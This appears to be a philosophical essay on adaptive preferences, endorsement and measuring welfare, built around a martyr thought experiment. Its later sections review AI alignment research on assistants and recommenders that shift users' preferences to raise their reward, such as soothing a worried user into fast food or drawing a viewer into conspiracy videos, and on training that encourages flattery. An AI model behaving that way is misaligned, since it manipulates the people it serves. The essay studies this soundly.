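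*Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* surveyed ordinary people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and an expression of who she was. Their opinions don't settle what is good for her, though they suggest that calling a preference adaptive is different from calling it irrational. We can also refuse to let a woman's low expectations decide how much help she gets without judging whether she is rational.

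### How sick people value their own health

Health services have to deal with adaptation when they decide which treatments to pay for. A common way to value a condition is the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If someone says eight, a year with the condition is worth 0.8 of a healthy year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that healthy people say ten years in a wheelchair would be as good as six healthy years, while people who use wheelchairs say eight. With the same money, a hospital could either cure two wheelchair users for ten years or save the life of a third, who would live ten more years uncured. Curing the two would gain the equivalent of eight healthy years by healthy people's estimate but only four by wheelchair users' estimate. Saving the third would gain six or eight, so the hospital would do more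 good by curing the two on the first estimate and by saving the third on the second.

| | Value from healthy people (0.6) | Value from wheelchair users (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Curing two people | 2 × 10 × 0.4 = 8 | 2 × 10 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Saving the third | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

The hospital should cure the two if we go by healthy people's answers, but save the third if we go by wheelchair users' answers. The more content disabled people are, the stronger the case for keeping them alive and the weaker the case for paying for a cure.

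Researchers have long argued about whether to use patients' values or the general public's. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review, started with 3,651 articles and found 82 that gave arguments for either side. It sorted the arguments into 16 themes in favour of patients and 19 in favour of the public. These counts can't settle which values to use, since one good argument may be worth more than several bad ones.

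Researchers also disagree about how large the difference is. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies, in which patients' preferences did not differ significantly from the public's. A later, larger meta-analysis suggested that they did.

Part of the explanation may be that people weren't always valuing the same thing. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, reports that an earlier meta-analysis found that patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions, although patients gave significantly lower values when researchers used the time trade-off. Patients gave higher values than the public when they rated their own health and the public rated a description. So being ill doesn't seem to make people value illness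 in general more highly, and if patients have adapted, they have adapted to the condition they live with.

Patients might rate their own condition more highly than outsiders do for several reasons, which have different consequences for a welfare calculation. Healthy people may think only about what a wheelchair user can't do and forget that she still has her friends and her work, in which case the patients are right. She may also have found new things to enjoy, which make her life better than it was just after her accident. Or she may use the scale differently, and call a day good that she would once have called mediocre. And some patients may be like the fox, having stopped wanting to walk because it was painful to keep wanting it.

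The time trade-off avoids some of the problems with rating scales because patients say how many years of life they would give up for full health, rather than giving a mark out of ten. But if a patient refuses to give up any years, we can't tell from her answer whether she has a good life or has forgotten what she is missing, and asking her again won't necessarily help.

Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive. If a deaf woman says she is no worse off for being deaf, a critic who calls her preference adaptive must already think deafness is bad for her, so he can't use the label as evidence that it is. A majority could dismiss the contentment of any minority in the same way. It would also be odd to believe disabled people about their own well-being only when they say they are miserable.

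The widows near Calcutta are different, because we can find out whether people have enough food without asking how satisfied they are. Blood pressure doesn't depend on anyone's expectations either. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports of their health in an Indian survey with diagnostic tests on the same people. The reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. That confirms Sen's suspicion of such reports, but not necessarily his explanation. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so many people probably didn't know they had it, and may have been quite ready to complain if a doctor had told them.

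A better test of adaptation is whether people in similar health rate it differently. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a national survey from 1995–96 that asked older people to rate their health and recorded their illnesses and disabilities. They found that a woman's region generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

An analyst could use comparisons of this kind to correct people's ratings. Suppose women with the same disabilities rate their health at 7 out of 10 in one region and 5 in another. She could subtract 2 from the ratings in the first region before comparing them. But this works only if she has recorded everything that matters. If women in the first region have kinder families, they may be right to feel better, and subtracting 2 would remove a real benefit from the comparison.

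### Correcting the total

Discounting an adaptive preference may be sensible when someone has learned to want something bad for her, such as to stay with a violent husband, but it makes things worse for the villagers. If we halve the strength of their wants because they grew up in deprivation, the clinic's total falls from 80 to 40 and the golf course wins by a larger margin. Their wants are already too weak, and we would have to multiply them by 4.5 to reach the strength of 9 they would have after five years with a clinic.

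An analyst who discounts or multiplies people's preferences has to decide how much they ought to want things. The risk of paternalism is considerable, because she would make the largest corrections to the preferences of people with the hardest lives. She might also use the correction to get the result she wanted from the start.

Letting people try the alternative and then asking them again is less presumptuous. The district could open a clinic for a year. Mill relied on a similar idea when he argued that people who had tried both liberty and its absence would prefer liberty. However, the method is biased because people tend to value things more once they have them. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who uses this tendency to argue that we can't justify our laws by appealing to preferences those laws helped to create. If the villagers get a year with a clinic, in fairness the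 townspeople should get a year with a golf course before we ask either group again.

A trial is also harmless only when people can easily refuse it or go back. A temporary clinic is easy to refuse because nobody has to visit it. Making a woman leave her husband for a year so that she can compare life with and without him would be outrageous, even if she later said she was glad. And a trial is no use to the volunteer, because nobody can try being dead.

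Nussbaum's remedy is to begin with capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. Her list of central capabilities includes being healthy, having enough to eat and being safe from violence. Lacking any of these matters whether or not the person minds. Sen likewise argues that when someone can't get the nourishment she needs, that failure matters in itself, not only because it dissatisfies her.

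Nussbaum deliberately applies this unevenly. She thinks that when people choose basic political principles, a habit of wanting something on her list should count, but an equally strong habit of not wanting it shouldn't. The villagers therefore have a claim to the clinic whether their desire for it rates 2 or 9. The golfers could make a similar claim, since Nussbaum thinks play matters too, but theirs is weaker because they can presumably play something else, while the villagers have nowhere else to take a sick child.

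This is less democratic than counting everyone's wants as they are, which Nussbaum calls subjective welfarism. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good. She thinks desire gives some support to the list, partly because we respect people by taking what they want seriously. She tries to limit the paternalism by requiring governments to provide the capability rather than the result. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, and the district can build the clinic without making anyone see the doctor.

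Robeyns points out that this limit leaves the original problem partly unsolved. A woman who has access to a clinic but believes it isn't for people like her may never go, and someone who looks only at capabilities will treat this as her free choice. If the villagers write the list themselves, they may also leave out things they have learned not to expect. If outsiders write it, we must again ask what entitles them to.

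Nussbaum's list also doesn't include weights for comparing one capability with another. A clinic and a school would both give people capabilities she considers central, so if the district has to choose between them, it still needs some way to weigh those capabilities. We also can't use the list to determine whether a martyr benefits from his death. The volunteer has a real opportunity to live, and taking it away from him would be an injustice. But once he has that opportunity and gives it up, a theory of capabilities is of little further help in judging how well he is doing.

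Khader recommends talking to people before trying to change their preferences. In her "deliberative perfectionist" approach, an aid worker who suspects that some women have adaptive preferences first tries to find out with them how those preferences affect their lives. If the suspicion seems justified, they look together for a way to change things. A review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* explains that Khader wants public institutions to intervene without denying the women's agency, and to help them fulfill their own deeper wish to flourish. Robeyns mentions that Ina Conradie has worked in a similar way with women in a South African township.

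Widening people's options in this way and then letting them choose is the least paternalistic remedy. It is also the best way to tell the mother in the famine from the woman who eats last, since only the mother will immediately eat the second meal. If the other woman still doesn't eat, her family and neighbours can talk to her about it, but nobody has to force food on her. The aid worker also has to accept that what she took for resignation may have been a sensible decision about how to spend very little money.

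But options cost money, so the district has to choose between the clinic and the golf course even if it promises to let people choose afterwards. It should probably look at how much illness the clinic would prevent, whatever the villagers now say they want. A desire theorist can accept that measure as a prediction of what the villagers will want once they have the clinic, though someone who thinks health is good in itself doesn't need the prediction.

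Suppose a second man tells the commander at the bridge that he will go. He is as young and healthy as the volunteer, but he has been hungry and out of work for most of his life, and he values his remaining forty years at only 10. The total rises by 30 − 10 = 20 if he goes and falls by 10 if the volunteer goes, so someone who took both men's figures at face value would send the poor man. His life may really turn out that bad, or he may only have learned to expect it to. If the commander can give him some land and enough to eat, she should do that before asking whether he still wants to die.

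## Testing whether a person endorses a preference, and what to do when preferences change

Suppose the poor man at the bridge gets his land and enough to eat, and a month later he still wants to die there. The commander may wonder whether the wish is really his own or something he is driven by, like a craving. Philosophers have suggested several tests, and most involve asking whether he approves of the wish, or would if he knew more.

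### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of his craving for it. If the craving leads him to take the drug, Frankfurt thought, he can sensibly say that it moved him against his will.

But being glad to have a desire isn't quite the same as endorsing it. *Frankfurt's Theory* gives his example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She would like to crave the drug, because that would help her understand her patients, but she doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a desire to be the one that moves you to act. So the commander should ask the man whether he wants to act on his wish to die. He might be proud of such a brave wish and still hope that his wish to see his daughter again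 proves stronger.

Frankfurt meant his test to explain free will and what makes someone a person, and it makes a poor theory of welfare. A man who is ashamed of loving soap operas may still greatly enjoy an evening watching one. People can also learn to approve of a desire as they acquire it, as with the woman who eats last.

### Adding information

Richard Brandt suggested testing whether a desire would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", as Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. In this procedure, a person thinks about the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, without anyone telling him what he ought to want. Suppose a woman fills her house with tinned food because her parents once went hungry. If she keeps reminding herself that she has a good pension and lives next to a shop, she may stop wanting the tins, but if she still wants them, her desire passes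 the test.

The right desires might not survive this test. A surgeon who vividly imagined every cut from the patient's point of view might lose her wish to operate, even though nothing was wrong with that wish. And a desire someone picked up at age four may be too deep for any amount of information to change.

Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want that person to want, given the person's actual situation. This adviser must be fully and vividly informed about the person and their circumstances, and must make no mistakes in reasoning. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains why we might need an adviser, rather than just asking what the informed version would want for himself. Suppose a labourer has never learned any mathematics. A fully informed version of him would know the joy of proving complicated theorems and might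 want to spend the afternoon on one, but the labourer would be miserable doing that.

### Whether anyone could be the adviser

The adviser has to know what it would be like to live each possible life. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that, for some choices, nobody could have enough information about all the options at once to judge them well.

Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the difficulty with ice cream. You can try liquorice and peach and decide which you like, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes. But you can't compare a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of cheerful obtuseness in this way, because you have to be sensitive to other people's feelings to appreciate the first fully and insensitive to them to appreciate the second. An adviser who could do both would change so readily that she would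 have no character of her own with which to prefer either.

Living one life after the other wouldn't let her compare them properly. If she remembered the sympathetic life, she couldn't be truly obtuse in the next one, and if she forgot it, she would have nothing to compare the next one with. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable for reasons of this kind.

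The volunteer's adviser would have the same problem. She would have to know what it is like to be an old man who ran away from the bridge and forgave himself long ago, and also what it is like to be a young man who could never forgive himself for running. The old man may think the young one is a fool, and the young one may find him contemptible. It is hard to see how she could feel the full force of both opinions.

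Even if such an adviser were possible, we might not want her advice. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limitations we imagine away do much to shape our capacity to value things as we do. Someone who had experienced every possible life might find all the ordinary ones boring. Loeb thought the adviser would differ so much from the person she advised that it was hard to see why her wishes should matter to his good. Rosati adds that he may not care what she wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would like her to.

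Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine the adviser leads to puzzles, but not that the adviser is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, not to one who knows only everything that the person himself could know. Retreating to this second adviser seems sensible. If you are thinking of moving from the city to the country, it helps to talk to a friend who has lived in both places, even though she hasn't lived every possible life in either.

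But Shemmer raises a problem that remains even if the adviser knows much less. Suppose she wants a life of leisure for herself and one of hard work for the person she advises. We shouldn't conclude that hard work is good for him, because she may just enjoy seeing him suffer. Requiring her to be benevolent would bring back the circularity that threatened Darwall's theory, since being benevolent means wanting someone's welfare.

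The problem affects martyrs even if nobody is cruel. The volunteer cares about the villagers, so his adviser presumably does too, and learning more about them may make her care more. She might want him to go to the bridge for their sake, while being quite sure that it would be bad for him.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

When people's choices seem confused, economists usually try to work out what those people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this often assumes each of us has a perfectly rational person inside, whose preferences we could identify if we removed the psychology around them. They see no reason to believe that such a person exists.

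In one of their examples, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. The experimenters gave other students the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and the median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so it seems irrational for the wording to make so much difference. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week, such as an apple or a Mars bar. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. Again, we can't tell from the choices whether picking the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

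Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. The volunteer's case is less clear, like the Mars bar example. Suppose he wants to go to the bridge when the commander asks him after a friend's funeral, but wants to stay alive when she asks him after breakfast with his children. We could say that grief has distorted his true preference, that comfort has, or that he has no true preference.

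Fumagalli replied to this objection in 2025. He argues that someone who bases welfare on informed preferences only needs to say how accurate and consistent a preference must be, and doesn't have to believe in a hidden person who holds it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly argues that correcting preferences means making them fit together properly, whatever mental process produced them.

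To show how this could work, Fumagalli describes an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They treat one option as better for a person than another if he never chooses the other when both are available. If he sometimes chooses each, they leave the question open, unless he has plainly misunderstood what he was choosing between. Suppose one student would give both median figures for the mug. We can then say that buying a mug makes her better off if it costs $2 and doesn't if it costs $9, but we can't say whether it does at $5.

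This is a good answer to the charge of believing in little rational people, but it is less useful as a guide to action because it may leave open the questions we most wanted to settle. If the volunteer's answer depends on whether he has just been to a funeral, the commander can't use the approach to determine whether going is better for the volunteer. If the volunteer always says he wants to go, the approach counts going as better for him, although he will lose forty years. Fumagalli doesn't try to deal with preferences for self-sacrifice, because he thinks people who accept his theory can disagree about them.

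### Endorsing something that is bad for you

The volunteer could pass every one of these tests. He wants to go, he wants to act on that wish, and he would want the same if he knew all the facts. His answer stays the same however the commander words the question. But if she asks whether dying will be good for him, he may find the question absurd. He thinks dying will be very bad for him and that the villagers are worth dying for.

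A mother who gives her daughter a kidney is in much the same position. She may fully endorse her decision, and the surgeon should respect it, but he shouldn't record losing a kidney as a benefit to her health.

If a desire theory counted only the desires that people endorse, it would sensibly leave out the addict's craving. But it would still count the volunteer's wish at its full strength of 45, because he endorses that wish after careful thought.

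The commander should ask separately what she may do to the volunteer and how well his life will go. His considered decision matters a great deal to the first question, but the figure she enters for his welfare has to answer the second. Suppose the villagers would gain 60 instead of 30, so that the total would rise by 20 even though the man who went to the bridge lost 40. She still couldn't simply order a man to die there if he didn't want to go. The volunteer's consent removes that objection, but he still loses 40.

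That loss of welfare also doesn't entitle the commander to run his life, for example by locking him up for his own good. The tests of endorsement mainly help her decide what she may do. She has less reason to defer to a wish that he is ashamed of, or one that he would lose if he knew about the ford upstream.

### The recruit who changed his mind

Suppose a clerk, also thirty, joins the resistance. He thinks martyrdom is a waste of life, and writes to ask his sister to fetch him if he ever says otherwise. He spends six months at a remote training camp, where the instructors praise the dead every evening, keep his sister's letters from him, and tell him his family has forgotten him. By the end he wants to die at the bridge. He is glad he wants to, and thinks he was a coward when he wrote to his sister. His sister then arrives at the camp with the letter he sent her.

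The sister wants the commander to go by what her brother thought before the training. That seems right in his case but wrong as a general rule. Suppose another man grew up in the camp, longed to be a martyr at eighteen, and changed his mind after a year abroad. If the earlier self always has authority, the commander should send him to the bridge, and what any of us believed when we were young would always override what we came to believe later.

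If a welfare calculation uses a recruit's preferences after training, it respects him as he is now, but it also lets his instructors decide the result. Before the training, dying would have lowered his welfare by 40. If the instructors give him a wish to die with a strength of 45, and the calculation counts that wish as part of his welfare, dying now raises it by 5, even though they have given him nothing except the wish. They could do the same to everyone in the camp, and more thorough training would make martyrdom look more beneficial.

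The commander could refuse to send the recruit unless his earlier and later selves both agree. This protects him only because he stays alive by default. Suppose a drinker now wants to give up alcohol, but his earlier self would have hated the idea. If any change needs both selves' consent, he has to go on drinking. The commander could instead weigh the recruit's two selves, perhaps by how long each lasts. He opposed martyrdom for most of his adult life and has favoured it for a few months. But if he stays alive, he may go on favouring it for forty years, whereas if he dies tomorrow, his later self will have lasted only those few months. So the weights would depend on the decision they were supposed to help her make.

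Looking at how he changed seems more promising. The instructors lied to him and cut him off from people who might have disagreed. If he reads his sister's letters and no longer wants to die, we can be fairly sure the wish depended on the lies. But he may read them and say he is grateful to the instructors for hiding them. People sometimes come to hold good views in bad ways. A boy whose aunt bullied him into practising the piano may love music at forty, and nobody thinks he should give it up. People can also arrive at a terrible idea by reading widely and thinking for themselves.

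We also can't reject a preference just because someone else deliberately produced it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that schools try to make children value fairness and self-control, and health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. The instructors who taught someone to want martyrdom would probably say that they were doing the same kind of thing.

The commander should probably still judge by the process, since the other rules fail in more ordinary cases. She could send the recruit home for a few months and let him talk to anyone he likes. If he still wants to go when he comes back, she has about as much reason to respect his wish as the volunteer's, though a fair process wouldn't make his death any better for him.

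### When a machine changes what someone wants

The recruit's instructors knew what they were doing, but an AI system could learn to change people's preferences without anyone planning it, just because people with different preferences give it higher ratings. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Researchers commonly describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues add the state of mind of the person whose preferences supply the scores, which they write as θ. It includes her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.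 The score for an action then depends on θ, and the next situation s′ and the next state of mind θ′ both depend on what the system does:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

T is the probability that the situation s and her state of mind θ will be followed by s′ and θ′ if the system takes action a. So the system can raise its score by doing what she likes or by changing what she likes.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, and to refuse if she later asks for fast food. The assistant has learned that people are more satisfied if it soothes their worries. Suppose it has two evenings, and that Alice would score its actions like this (the figures are invented):

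| What the assistant does that evening | Alice's score while worried | Alice's score once relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her cook vegetables | 5 | 8 |
| Tells her not to worry and orders a burger | −6 | 20 |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 |

Alice starts out worried and stays worried unless the assistant soothes her. If it helps her cook on both evenings, it scores 5 + 5 = 10. If it orders burgers on both, she is annoyed on the first evening and delighted on the second, so it scores −6 + 20 = 14. An assistant that maximizes the total will order burgers. This makes her easier to please without serving her any better, because once she is relaxed, she gives the assistant higher marks for everything, including doing nothing.

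The figure of 14 reflects what Alice would really feel at the time, so we can't simply call it wrong. But while she is worried, she would score the two burgers at −12 and the two evenings of cooking at 10. Once she is relaxed, she would score the burgers at 40 and the cooking at 16. No plan is best on both sets of scores, so the assistant's choice of plan depends on which set it uses.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. The table shows what the assistant would do under each if it had to settle on one definite plan.

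| Criterion | Whose scores the assistant adds up | What it does for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice's at each moment | Orders burgers |
| Final reward | Alice's at the end, applied to both evenings | Orders burgers |
| Initial reward | Alice's at the start, applied to both evenings | Helps her cook |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Helps her cook |
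| Constrained real-time reward | Alice's at each moment, but it may not alter how her preferences develop | Helps her cook |
| Myopic reward | Alice's for the present evening only | Helps her cook |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Alice the designer thinks is right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Both, and neither may prefer having no assistant | Helps her cook |

The last name is short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability". A plan passes if it meets two conditions. First, in every state of mind the person could get into, she would rate the plan at least as high as being left alone. Second, no other plan that meets the first condition would be rated higher in some state of mind and lower in none.

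Most of these criteria give the right result for Alice, but each fails in other cases. Real-time reward fails whenever the system has enough time to gain from changing someone. In another example, Bob hates conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him a video about one, he will become a believer and want more. He rates the first video −100, each later video 100, and each time the system leaves him alone 10. Over two steps, showing him videos totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Final reward is even worse, because it counts only what Bob thinks afterwards, so showing him a single video scores 100.

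Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sensible. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he somehow stops believing, it will try to convert him back. Using initial reward can also lead an assistant to push people into changes they regret. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that followed his initial ambition would talk him into writing poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he was. The natural shifts and privileged criteria can have the same result, and an assistant that uses natural shifts also would not help Derek become wiser than he would have been without it.

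A myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, can't plan to change someone for the sake of later rewards. But it will show people a lot of clickbait, because they click on sensational headlines straight away and only later get tired of the site. A system that looks further ahead would help here, and Carroll and colleagues say this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring such systems. So we can't solve the problem just by changing how far ahead systems look.

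The constrained criterion and ParetoUD have the opposite fault, since they can rule out almost everything the system could do. Under the constrained criterion, doing nothing is the only acceptable plan in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. ParetoUD allows influence only if it is an improvement by every set of scores. The Bob who hates conspiracy theories would rather have no system than one that shows him any, so the system can only leave him alone.

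There is good reason to doubt that anyone will find a ninth criterion that always works. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. They give Diana's example the same figures as Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula based only on the figures can produce both results. Alice's example has the same problem. If her worry about food were an eating disorder, and her doctor had told her to relax and have a burger, we would want the assistant to soothe her, even though every number in her table could stay the same.

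### What researchers have proposed and what they have tested

The examples with Bob and Diana show that each criterion can fail, but not how often real systems change people's preferences, and Carroll and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They do think that some existing training methods resemble the criteria that go wrong. Training a recommender system on clicks, for instance, is close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its finished answers is close to using final reward, which can encourage the chatbot to flatter people or hide things from them. Carroll had also worked on a program that learns how users' preferences change, but he and his co-workers tested it in simulations.

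Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is also a proposal. They think designers should stop treating people's preferences as a fixed target and try to govern how AI systems change them over time. For example, they want a person's preferences to stay coherent and grounded in fact, and they want her to endorse them on reflection. They also want limits on manipulation.

The recruit's case is a reason to require several of these conditions. His wish to die is coherent and he endorses it, so he would pass if coherence and endorsement were the only requirements. He fails because the instructors lied to him and manipulated him. But someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and a designer who wrote her own opinion into a system used by millions of people would also have a good deal of influence over them.

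The experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite test narrower claims than those in their proposal. In one, researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people, and the agents encouraged certain pairs to cooperate. Cooperation increased across the network. This is evidence that even a simple system can change how people behave, but it doesn't show that their preferences changed or that the change in behavior would have lasted.

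There is better evidence that asking people to choose can alter what they want. In studies that Kanwal and Tran describe, people often valued an option more after choosing it and valued the one they had turned down less. This happened most when they had been unsure what they wanted. Suppose the commander asks for volunteers in front of the whole unit, and asks a man whether he is certain only after he has stepped forward. Stepping forward may have made him more certain. She would learn more by asking each man in private, before he has told anyone that he will go.

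## Inferring welfare from behaviour and stated wants

Suppose three men tell the commander in private that they will go to the bridge. The first is the glory-seeker and the second is the rescuer. The third wants to live, but his comrades have said they will shoot him if he stays, and he is too frightened to tell the commander about the threat. His comrades are bluffing, so he would come to no harm if he refused.

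If we count only what each man wants for his own sake, as Barrett suggests, the figures for the first two don't change. The third man also loses forty years worth 40, and his terror on his last day lowers his welfare by another 5.

| Why he goes | Change in his welfare | Change in the total, with +30 for the villagers |
|---|---|---|
| He wants glory for himself | 45 − 40 = +5 | +35 |
| He wants the villagers to be safe | −40 | −10 |
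| He believes his comrades' threat | −40 − 5 = −45 | −15 |

Someone who only saw the men walk to the bridge couldn't tell which row to use. If she measured their welfare by what they were willing to give up, she would record the same large benefit for all three, including the one who went because he was afraid.

### One act and many possible goals

Watching the men for longer would help, since the third might try to slip away at night and the first might ask whether there will be a memorial. But no amount of watching is enough by itself. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation he could face. They asked whether an AI system in that position could work out the person's goals in order to help him achieve them.

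They describe a person by two things. One is his goals, R, which give a score to each action in each situation. The other is his planner, p, which is whatever turns his goals into actions, including all his biases and mistakes. Together they produce his behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find both p and R. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are. Any first number will do if we choose the second to suit it, and any goals will do if we choose a suitable planner. For example, all these descriptions fit everything the second man would ever do:

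- He wants the villagers to be safe, and he is sensible about getting what he wants.
- He wants the villagers to die, and he always does whatever will most frustrate his own wants.
- He wants nothing, and simply does what he does.
- He wants to make exactly the movements he makes, and he succeeds perfectly.

Asking him what he wants won't rule out any of these possibilities, because his answers are part of his behaviour. If he wanted the villagers dead but always acted against his own wants, he would tell us how much he loved them.

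Nobody would take the last three descriptions seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we don't reject them for being more complex than the first. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn the first description into the second by reversing both the man's goals and what his planner does with them, which takes only two minus signs. The third and fourth are among the shortest descriptions possible, because any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and these two add almost nothing to that.

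A sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer how much someone likes chocolate from what he paid, we would have to know how much the digits affected the price. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible description is longer but don't prove it, and they admit that someone could invent a programming language in which it was the shortest. But the point about minus signs holds in any ordinary programming language, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether a man wants something or its opposite.

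A machine that guessed wrong about a person's goals could do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about how far a plan can fall short of the best one for a given goal. Whatever plan the machine follows, there is some goal it can't rule out for which the shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any plan and any goal.

Their other example involves more ordinary people. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think that Bob probably doesn't have the pair. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have it. The two goals require opposite outcomes, but a sensible person could call in pursuit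 of either.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

We could learn more about Alice by watching her play when she knows what cards Bob has. If she calls when she can see she will win, she presumably wants the money. But this follows only if we assume she isn't trying to frustrate her own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption "normative", because it concerns what counts as acting reasonably and we can't get it from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share many such assumptions.

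Machine learning researchers usually assume that people mostly do what serves their goals but make random mistakes. This assumption works well enough for someone who occasionally presses the wrong button, but badly for Harsanyi's smoker, who says he wants to quit. If he lights forty cigarettes a day, it is extremely unlikely that all forty are random mistakes, so a machine using this assumption would infer that he loves smoking.

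Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Many apparently irrational habits then make sense, because working everything out afresh would take too long. A choice someone has thought about for a week also becomes better evidence of his goals than one made in a hurry. Tan and colleagues think this assumption may rule out the man who always acts against himself, which simplicity could not do.

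Inferring people's welfare from their behaviour and stated wants seems reasonable for most purposes, but it can mislead us about martyrs. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade has about a second to think, yet few of us would doubt that he wanted to save his friends. A recruit may have six months at a training camp to think about becoming a martyr, while his instructors lie to him throughout.

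To understand the third man, we also need to know what he believes will happen if he refuses and who told him so. The commander could tell all three men that she will protect anyone who stays behind. If one of them then goes home, she has learned something she couldn't have learned by watching him walk to the bridge.

Even if the commander worked out all their goals correctly, she couldn't use R to measure their welfare, because the mission that kills the second man scores highly on his goals.

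### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers of AI systems have to infer what people want on a very large scale. In the common method where raters choose the better of two answers, a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Tan and colleagues describe the formula behind it, which for two answers is

P(A) = e^(βr_A) / (e^(βr_A) + e^(βr_B))

P(A) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A, r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, and β is how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance, a 1-point lead raises A's chance to about 73 per cent, and a 2-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. The developers adjust the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, then train the AI system to produce answers with high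 scores.

These scores measure how consistently people choose an answer, not how much it adds to their welfare. Suppose 88 out of 100 people prefer an answer about headaches because it has tidier paragraphs, and 73 out of 100 prefer another because it warns that two medicines are dangerous together. The tidy paragraphs give the first answer a lead of 2 points, and the warning gives the second a lead of 1, although the warning might save someone's life.

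We also can't tell from the choices how much the raters care. If 73 per cent choose A, then β multiplied by A's lead is about 1. The lead could be 1 point among careful raters, for whom β is 1, or 10 points among careless ones, for whom β is 0.1. Adding 100 to every score also leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward model can rank answers, but its scores don't show whether anyone is well off.

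Then there is the question of why someone chose an answer. Suppose a woman has written an angry letter to her brother and asks an AI assistant what it thinks. One answer tells her that the letter is excellent. The other points out that the third paragraph is cruel. She might choose the first for any of these reasons:

- She thinks it will help her get what she wants from her brother.
- She thinks people ought to be encouraging, and approves of it on principle.
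- The assistant has been helpful all evening, and it feels rude to mark it down.
- She is tired and would like some praise.

Only the first reason is about how the letter will affect her life, and she may be wrong about that. The last reason is also about her welfare, but only for the next few minutes. The reward model gets the same information whatever her reason was.

Better instructions to raters help a little. Tan and colleagues note that developers often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they like it. A rater can then mark an answer as helpful even though it annoys her. But she is judging how good the answer is of its kind, which may have little to do with her own welfare. Tan and colleagues also imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI system that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes and still think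 that nobody should build it. A designer could use their answers to learn what they would enjoy, but not what they think is right.

### What people look at and what they say they want

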